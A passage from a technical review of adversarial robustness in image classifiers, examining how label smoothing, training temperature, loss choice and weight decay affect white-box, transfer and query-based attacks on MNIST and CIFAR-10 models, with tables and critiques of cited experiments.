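ODI chooses starting points for which the network's logits differ widely. It removed almost all of the smoothed network's apparent protection, while the adversarially trained network lost about two points. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary network also reduced the smoothed network's accuracy to only 8.15%, so the smoothed network still had many adversarial examples within the limit.

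Label smoothing can also mask gradients during adversarial training. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) combined smoothing with FGSM training from larger random starting perturbations, and found that this masking inflated the measured robustness. Summers and Dinneen, however, found that an L2 penalty on the logits improved ordinary adversarial training and accounted for slightly more than half of the gain from pairing the logits of clean and attacked images. They used a ten-step PGD attack for this comparison, so gradient masking may explain part of the improvement.

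### Training at a high temperature

Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, changed cross-entropy in an even simpler way. They divided the logits by a temperature τ during training and removed it for testing and for the attacks. A ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 gave these results at an L∞ limit of 8/255:

| Training temperature | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini–Wagner |
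|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 0% | 19.2% |
| 10 | 95.4% | 0.6% | 39.8% |
| 30 | 95.3% | 91.1% | 43.4% |
| 100 | 95.1% | 94.3% | 37.3% |

Xuan and colleagues attribute the PGD results to the arrangement of the classes. After training at a high temperature, an image's features are about equally far from all the wrong classes, so no class is an obvious target for an untargeted attack. They note that the networks are not robust to targeted attacks and that the logit-ratio loss in AutoAttack in effect selects a target.

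The scale of the logits is a simpler explanation. Training at τ = 100 divides the logits by 100, so a gap of 200 counts as a gap of 2 and training keeps widening it. When the temperature returns to 1, the wrong class has a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, which rounds to zero in single precision, so PGD has no gradient to follow. Xuan and colleagues removed the temperature to avoid weakening the attack's gradients, but when the logits are this large, removing it weakens them. Dividing the logits by 100 again before the attack would be an easy way to test this explanation.

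### Other losses under attack

*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) calls AutoAttack the usual standard because single gradient-based attacks often overestimate robustness. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) applies AutoAttack to every final model, alongside AutoPGD with the cross-entropy loss.

Even a weak attack can show that a defence fails. *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem* (2026) compares cross-entropy with several losses meant to make training less sensitive to bad data. It attacks every network only with FGSM, using gradients from the cross-entropy loss. At 8/255, several of these losses kept high accuracy on MNIST, but this is little evidence of robustness because FGSM takes only one step. On PathMNIST, a dataset of tissue images, accuracy collapsed for all of them. A stronger attack could only have lowered accuracy further,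 so the PathMNIST result is good evidence that these losses do not protect a classifier in general.

The evidence is better for square loss, the squared difference between the network's outputs and a fixed target for each class. *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (2021) compares it with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 using AutoAttack. Networks trained with square loss were consistently more accurate under attack, but still far from robust. Replacing cross-entropy with square loss, apparently within adversarial training, raised robust accuracy by about three percentage points without lowering clean accuracy. This gain is much smaller than those reported for codewords, label smoothing or high temperatures, but it was measured with a much stronger test.

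## Adversarial examples carried from one model to another

In a transfer attack, regularisation may make the surrogate a better or worse source of adversarial examples, and it may make the target model easier or harder to fool with examples made elsewhere. An experiment that changes both models at once can't separate these effects. The 2013 experiment by Szegedy and colleagues included enough combinations to separate them roughly.

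### Transfer between classifiers with different L2 penalties

Szegedy and colleagues made L-BFGS examples on six MNIST classifiers and fed each set to the other five. Three of the classifiers were their linear softmax models, with L2 coefficients of 0.0001, 0.01 and 1. The others were two sigmoid networks with two hidden layers (of 100 or 200 units each) and a network built on an autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct its input. Each set of examples had just enough distortion to bring its source's accuracy down to zero. The last four columns give the error rates of four target models on the altered training images:

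| Source of the examples | Distortion (root mean square) | Linear, 0.0001 | Linear, 0.01 | Linear, 1 | Sigmoid, 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 0 | 6.7% | 10% | 21.2% | 0% |
| Linear, 0.0001 | 0.062 | 100% | 11.7% | 22.7% | 2% |
| Linear, 0.01 | 0.10 | 87.1% | 100% | 35.2% | 35.9% |
| Linear, 1 | 0.14 | 71.9% | 76.2% | 100% | 48.1% |
| Sigmoid, 100 units | 0.058 | 28.9% | 13.7% | 21.1% | 100% |
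| Sigmoid, 200 units | 0.065 | 38.2% | 14% | 23.8% | 20.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.10 | 5.0% | 10.1% | 18.3% | 0% |

Adversarial examples made from the weakly penalised linear model hardly affected the other models. They raised the error of the model with a penalty of 0.01 from 10% to 11.7%, whereas examples made from the 0.01 model raised the weakly penalised model's error from 6.7% to 87.1%. A stronger penalty on the source model seems to produce examples that transfer much better, but those examples also had about 60% more distortion because their source model was harder to fool.

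The size of the perturbation alone doesn't explain the difference, since Gaussian noise with the same distortion of 0.10 did not harm accuracy. For two of the linear models, the error on noisy inputs was slightly below the clean error, so differences of two or three points in this table are probably not meaningful.

Errors along a row are measured on the same examples, so comparing them helps show the effect of penalising the target model. Examples from the smaller sigmoid network added 22 points to the error of the weakly penalised linear model, 4 points to that of the middle one and nothing to that of the strongly penalised one. Examples from the larger sigmoid network gave the same ordering. An L2 penalty on the target model therefore seems to have helped against these examples, although the most heavily penalised model misclassified a fifth of the clean images.

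Another of their experiments shows how strongly transfer depends on distortion. They split the MNIST training images in half and trained sigmoid networks with the same architecture on each half. Test images altered just enough to fool the first network fooled the second only 5.9% of the time, compared with its error of about 2% on unaltered images. Scaling up the same changes from a distortion of about 0.06 to 0.10 raised the rate to 43%, while Gaussian noise of that size produced an error rate of 2.7%. A method that finds the smallest successful change will therefore understate how well its examples could transfer. Comparisons between surrogates are fair only at equal distortion.

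### Why adversarial examples transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a simple estimate. If an attacker moves an image by an L2 distance ε along the surrogate's loss gradient, the target model's loss rises by about

ε × ‖∇ₓL_target‖ × cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two models' gradients. A white-box attack on the target model has cos φ = 1. With ε = 0.5 and a target gradient of length 4, a white-box attack adds 2 to the loss, and a transfer attack with cos φ = 0.3 adds 0.6. The length of the surrogate's own gradient doesn't appear in the formula, because the attack only uses its direction.

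Even a small cosine is useful in a space with thousands of dimensions. Two random changes to a CIFAR-10 image typically have a cosine of about 0.018 in absolute value. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) measured an average cosine of 0.141 between two ordinarily trained networks of different architectures, ResNet-18 and VGG16, in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*. By the estimate above, a transferred change is a seventh as effective as a white-box change of the same length, but nearly eight times as effective as a typical random one.

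Gradients align because models trained for the same task learn some of the same features. A linear classifier shows what regularisation does to this. Its weight vector has one part along the line between the class centroids, which every reasonable classifier shares, and a tilt away from that line, which may come from a few odd training images. Suppose again that the centroids are 10 apart. The table gives the average L2 change, made along the surrogate's weight vector, that brings an image to the target model's boundary:

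| Surrogate's tilt | Target model's tilt | Change needed, tilts in unrelated directions | Change needed, tilts in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 10° | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| 10° | 80° | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| 80° | 10° | 29 | 14 |
| 80° | 80° | 29 | 0.87 |

If the two models' tilts are unrelated, only the surrogate's tilt affects transfer. A strong tilt brings the target model's boundary closer to the images, but the surrogate's examples are misaligned with the direction to that boundary, and the two effects cancel. Regularising the target model then does not protect it from transferred examples, although it raises the white-box distance from 0.87 to 4.9. Regularising does help if both models tilt the same way, perhaps because they were trained on the same images.

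The 2013 results fit this picture fairly well. Examples from the weakly penalised linear model, which probably had the largest tilt, barely transferred to other models. That model was also the most vulnerable to examples from the sigmoid networks, which we would expect if models trained on the same images share some of their tilt.

### Regularised surrogates and regularised targets

Demontis and colleagues tested both surrogate and target models on MNIST 8s and 9s. They trained each on a separate set of 5,900 images and repeated the experiment on ten splits of the data. For each learning algorithm they compared a weakly and a strongly regularised version, chosen to have similar test accuracy. The neural networks had two hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, cross-entropy loss, and weight decay of either 0 or 0.01.

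The attack changes the score as much as it can within a fixed L2 limit, instead of stopping as soon as the label changes. Examples from weakly and strongly regularised surrogates therefore had the same distortion limit, which removes the main problem with the 2013 comparison. The attack also uses the gradient of the raw score rather than of the cross-entropy loss, so large logits don't make the gradient vanish.

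The strongly regularised surrogates produced better examples on average, and the difference was statistically significant for every learning algorithm, including the neural network. This remained true when the surrogates had only a fifth of the training images. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to the stability of the loss. If retraining a surrogate on a fresh sample of images changes its loss a lot around a given image, an attack on that surrogate is likely to end at a peak that other models don't share. Examples from surrogates with a less variable loss transferred better, and the gradients of those surrogates were better aligned with those of the target models.

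Strongly regularised target models had shorter loss gradients and were less vulnerable to white-box attack than weakly regularised ones of the same type. The evidence for their robustness is the lower error under attack, since a shorter gradient, like a small Lipschitz constant, proves little by itself. Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing gradient lengths across algorithms, because their weakly regularised logistic regression had the longest gradients but was not the easiest to fool.

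They found much the same pattern in a detector of malicious Android apps, where the attacker could only add features to an app. They recommend strong regularisation to attackers for their surrogate models, and to defenders as long as the model still performs well. However, the models they tested were small and had two classes, and the recommendation to defenders is less well supported than the one to attackers.

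### Smoothness against gradient similarity

The advice to attackers is more complicated for deep networks. Zhang and colleagues studied why a surrogate adversarially trained with a very small limit on the perturbations produces adversarial examples that transfer better than those from an ordinary surrogate, while a larger limit makes the surrogate worse. They attribute this to a trade-off between two properties.

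Zhang and colleagues consider two factors, smoothness and gradient similarity. They define smoothness through the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss with respect to the pixels. When this eigenvalue is small, the gradient stays nearly constant as the attack moves away from the image. Gradient similarity is the cosine from the formula above. As the perturbation limit in adversarial training increased, smoothness improved quickly and then levelled off, while similarity to ordinary target models kept falling. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to training on altered images, which moves the surrogate's training data away from the target model's.

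They trained ResNet-18 surrogates on CIFAR-10 in a dozen ways and attacked several target models with PGD. These are the success rates against an ordinary VGG16 at an L∞ limit of 8/255:

| How the surrogate was trained | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.4% | 32.7% |
| Label smoothing (0.1) | 44.8% | 9.0% |
| Adversarial training | 82.7% | 52.4% |
| Penalty on the loss gradient | 93.2% | 62.8% |
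| Penalty on the logit gradients | 91.3% | 69.6% |
| SAM | 94.1% | 65.7% |
| SAM and penalty on the logit gradients | 96.6% | 77.6% |

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) lowers the loss at the worst nearby setting of the weights, which leads training to flat regions. SAM made surrogates less smooth than the gradient penalties did, but adversarial examples from SAM surrogates generally transferred better on CIFAR-10 because the surrogates were more similar to the target models. SAM raised the cosine similarity with VGG16 from 0.141 to 0.196, while the penalty on the loss gradient barely changed it. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the gradient penalties usually beat SAM.

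Stronger smoothing doesn't always make a better surrogate, which Zhang and colleagues say partly conflicts with Demontis and colleagues. Label smoothing is the clearest counterexample. It made the surrogates smoother on both datasets but cut their cosine similarity with VGG16 to 0.047, and adversarial examples made on them transferred much worse than those made on ordinarily trained surrogates.

How much each property matters depends on the distortion limit. With VGG16 as the target, the correlation between similarity and success fell from 0.92 at a limit of 4/255 to 0.82 at 16/255, while the correlation for smoothness rose from 0.61 to 0.77. The success of a short step depends mostly on its initial direction, but for a longer step that direction must also remain useful further from the image.

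The comparison doesn't include weight decay, but Zhang and colleagues discuss a study that limited the spectral norm of the surrogate's weight matrices. This norm is the largest factor by which a layer's weights can stretch its input. Limiting it improved transfer, and they argue that this was because it made the surrogate smoother. Weight decay might have a similar effect in networks without batch normalisation.

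Gaussian noise should involve the same trade-off as adversarial training. For an image at a minimum of the loss, the worst change of length ε adds about ½ε² times the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, while the noise penalty depends on the trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues. Both methods therefore encourage smoothness, and both move the training data away from clean images. A little noise would probably improve a surrogate and a lot would probably make it worse, but the best σ would have to be found by experiment.

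### Noise-trained networks as source and target

Habib Zadeh and colleagues tried adversarial examples from their MNIST networks on one another. They used the plain CNN and the deep-RBF network with rejection, each trained with and without Gaussian noise. In this table, the deep-RBF networks have the metric-learning loss and the looser threshold of 98%. Each figure is the share of successful examples from the source that also fooled the target model:

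| Source | Target model | FGSM | IGSA | GA | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | CNN with noise | 39.4% | 1.94% | 22.7% | 2.22% |
| CNN | Deep-RBF | 23.8% | 0% | 16.6% | 0.55% |
| CNN | Deep-RBF with noise | 4.44% | 0% | 6.06% | 0% |
| CNN with noise | CNN | 54.1% | 14.6% | 49.2% | 7.66% |
| CNN with noise | Deep-RBF | 49.5% | 9.48% | 31.8% | 2.88% |
| CNN with noise | Deep-RBF with noise | 9.63% | 0% | 18.2% | 0.44% |
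| Deep-RBF | CNN | 27.8% | 19.1% | 36.6% | 4.03% |
| Deep-RBF | CNN with noise | 15.1% | 11.9% | 30.0% | 3.47% |
| Deep-RBF | Deep-RBF with noise | 0% | 2.80% | 6.66% | 0.11% |
| Deep-RBF with noise | CNN | 64.5% | 43.4% | 68.5% | 20.49% |
| Deep-RBF with noise | CNN with noise | 66.6% | 39.4% | 61.1% | 17.8% |
| Deep-RBF with noise | Deep-RBF | 56.2% | 39.4% | 51.8% | 26.2% |

Between the two CNNs, examples from the noise-trained network transferred better under all four attacks. Larger distortion may explain this, because the attacks search for the smallest change that works, and fooling a noise-trained network takes a larger one. Under IGSA, the noise-trained CNN's examples had about twice the distortion of the plain CNN's. FGSM gives the fairest comparison for the CNNs because the distortions were similar, at 0.323 and 0.305, and there the gap in transfer was smaller in relative terms.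 The two directions also have different target models, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the surrogate.

The effect of noise on the target model is easier to isolate, because both CNNs received the same examples from each deep-RBF network. The noise-trained CNN made fewer errors in seven of the eight comparisons. Under IGSA, for instance, examples from the deep-RBF network trained without noise fooled the noise-trained CNN 11.9% of the time and the plain CNN 19.1% of the time. Training with noise gave the CNN a little protection against transferred examples, but the larger examples from the noise-trained deep-RBF network still fooled it often.

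Some of the transfer rates are based on very few images. IGSA produced only about 103 successful examples on the plain CNN, so the 1.94% rate corresponds to two examples. At the tighter threshold, IGSA produced three examples on the noise-trained deep-RBF network, and all three fooled the plain CNN, for a transfer rate of 100%. The L-BFGS rates are more reliable because they are based on about 900 examples per network.

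Habib Zadeh and colleagues conclude that relatively few examples transfer between CNNs and deep-RBF networks. However, the low rates for the plain CNN's examples are largely due to their tiny distortions. Under IGSA and L-BFGS, these examples fooled even the other CNN only about 2% of the time. Rejection also lowers the rates, as when the noise-trained deep-RBF network mislabelled 4.44% of the plain CNN's FGSM examples and rejected another 50%. It rejected only 3.88% of the plain CNN's IGSA examples, presumably because such small changes left the images close to their class centres.

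### Targeted transfer

A targeted attack transfers only if it makes the second model choose the attacker's label, rather than just any wrong label. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the success rate of an ordinary surrogate against VGG16 fell from 71.4% for untargeted attacks to 32.7% for targeted ones. The targeted rate is still far above the 8% or so expected if VGG16 got 71.4% of the images wrong and spread its errors evenly over the nine wrong labels. The networks evidently share features that point towards particular classes.

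The surrogate's training matters more for targeted attacks. Combining SAM with the penalty on logit gradients multiplied the untargeted success rate by 1.4 and the targeted rate by 2.4. On ImageNette, with ResNet-50 surrogates and the same limit, the combination raised untargeted success against VGG16 from 28.7% to 76.6%, and targeted success from 10.4% to 50.0%. Light label smoothing cut the targeted rate in this setting to 1.6%.

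The attacks behind the deep-RBF tables were targeted, but Habib Zadeh and colleagues don't make clear whether a transferred example had to produce the original target label or just any error. They describe the rates as the error that the examples induce, which suggests that any error counted. If the label had to match, the rates for any error would be higher than those in the tables. The two criteria are the same when there are only two classes, as in the experiments of Demontis and colleagues, because any error then produces the target label.

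### Weak weight decay as a defence

A defender can't choose the attacker's surrogate but can choose the target model's weight decay. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, argue that less regularisation protects better against transfer, contrary to the advice of Demontis and colleagues. They start from an upper bound on the probability that an example fools both models. Each model contributes one term to the bound:

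ξ / ( ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − Kε² )

Here ξ is the model's average loss on clean data, ℓ is the smallest loss it gives to any wrong label on a clean image, B is the greatest length of its loss gradient and K is its greatest curvature. S is the highest cosine between the two models' gradients. Zimmer and Karame state that the bound falls when the target model becomes less smooth, with a higher K.

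The formula implies the opposite if nothing else changes, because a larger K shrinks the denominator and raises the bound. Their argument therefore has to rely on a less smooth target model having gradients unlike the surrogate's, which lowers the similarity S. But the bound isn't very sensitive to S. With ξ = 0.1, ℓ = 4, εB = 1 and ε = 0.5, if K rises from 2 to 4 while S falls from 0.25 to 0, the target model's term still rises from 0.058 to 0.077. Zimmer and Karame observed a fall in similarity of about this size, but they produced it by lowering the learning rate, not the weight decay.

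The experiments are more persuasive than the bound. Zimmer and Karame trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with SGD and varied one setting at a time. Their transfer attack used ten surrogates of various architectures together, with an L∞ limit of 8/255. For the query-based attack they used Square Attack with 500 queries per image. The table gives accuracies for single networks, averaged over three runs:

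| Weight decay | Clean | Under transfer attack | Under query-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| 0.000002 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 0.000004 | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| 0.000008 | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 0.00004 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 0.00008 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| 0.0005 (default) | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| 0.002 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

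At the default setting, the transfer attack fooled the network on almost every image. Very weak weight decay raised accuracy under the attack to as much as 0.41 but lowered clean accuracy by eight points. Accuracy under the attack more than doubled as the decay coefficient rose from 0.000001 to 0.000004, then fell to 0.18 at 0.000008, although clean accuracy hardly changed, so chance differences between runs may be large.

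Weak decay may only make the network unlike the surrogates, rather than protect it. All ten surrogates used the default settings, including weight decay of 0.0005. Robust accuracy was lowest for target models trained near that value and rose on both sides of it, reaching 0.11 at a decay of 0.01, where the network was underfitting. If weak decay moved the decision boundary farther from the images, the network should also do better under other attacks, but at a decay of 0.000004 its accuracy under the query-based attack was only 0.26. Many of the images it classified correctly under the transfer attack therefore probably had adversarial examples within the same limit that the attack missed.

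However, adversarial examples can transfer well even when the surrogate and target use different decay coefficients. Zimmer and Karame also trained sets of seven networks, each on a separate seventh of the data, and averaged their logits. Raising the decay from its default to 0.004 improved the ensemble's clean accuracy from 0.85 to 0.89 and its accuracy under query-based attack from 0.40 to 0.48, but reduced its accuracy under transfer from 0.63 to 0.06. With so little data per network, the ensemble may have needed stronger decay to learn the same features as the surrogates.

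One test would be to train the surrogates with weak decay too. If the transfer attack then succeeded, the protection would have come from the mismatch between the surrogates' training and the target's. Zhang and colleagues ran similar tests with other training methods. Examples from an ordinary surrogate fooled an adversarially trained VGG16 22% of the time, and examples from a surrogate with the same adversarial training fooled it 70% of the time. But against a VGG16 trained with label smoothing, matching the training lowered the success rate from 72% to 47%. Weakly decayed surrogates might also give poor examples, and an attacker would then need another way to imitate the target model.

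The conflict with Demontis and colleagues may come from the two factors in their formula. Weight decay can shorten the target model's gradient, which reduces the damage, but it can also align that gradient better with the surrogate's, which increases the damage. In their experiments on 8s and 9s, regularisation meaningfully changed how far images were from the boundary. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a well-aimed attack fools an ordinary network trained with typical weight decay on nearly every image, so a small gain in distance makes no difference and alignment decides the outcome. The weakly and strongly regularised models in Demontis and colleagues' experiments also had similar test accuracy, whereas the weakly decayed ResNets were clearly worse classifiers.

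Weight decay is a poor defence against attackers who can adapt. It lowers accuracy, and the evidence for it comes from tests in which the attacker always used the default settings.

### Weight decay under query-based attacks

A query-based attacker works on the target model itself, so being unlike other models offers no protection. Zimmer and Karame expect smoothness to help here, and cite a lower bound on the L2 change needed to raise the loss by an amount c:

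c/‖g‖ − 2Kc²/‖g‖³

where g is the loss gradient at the image and K is now the largest curvature there. With c = 1 and a gradient of length 5, the bound is 0.168 at K = 2 and 0.04 at K = 10. On this reasoning, stronger decay should improve robustness to queries, provided that it makes the network smoother.

Zimmer and Karame conclude that increasing weight decay improves robustness to query-based attacks, but the support for this comes mainly from ensembles trained on separate parts of the data. For single networks, accuracy under Square Attack varied between 0.23 and 0.34 with no clear trend for coefficients up to 0.004, then dropped to 0.16 at 0.008 and 0.01, where clean accuracy also fell. For ensembles of three networks trained on evenly divided data, accuracy under attack rose from 0.35 at a decay of 0.000001 to 0.46 at the default, then fell to 0.32 at 0.01. Clean accuracy rose from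 0.82 to 0.92 and then fell to 0.86, so part of the gain under attack may reflect a better classifier.

Even the best of these figures would probably not hold against an attack allowed more queries. The bound concerns the size of the smallest successful change, but an attack limited to 500 queries can also fail because it runs out of queries before finding such a change. AutoAttack allows Square Attack 5,000 queries.
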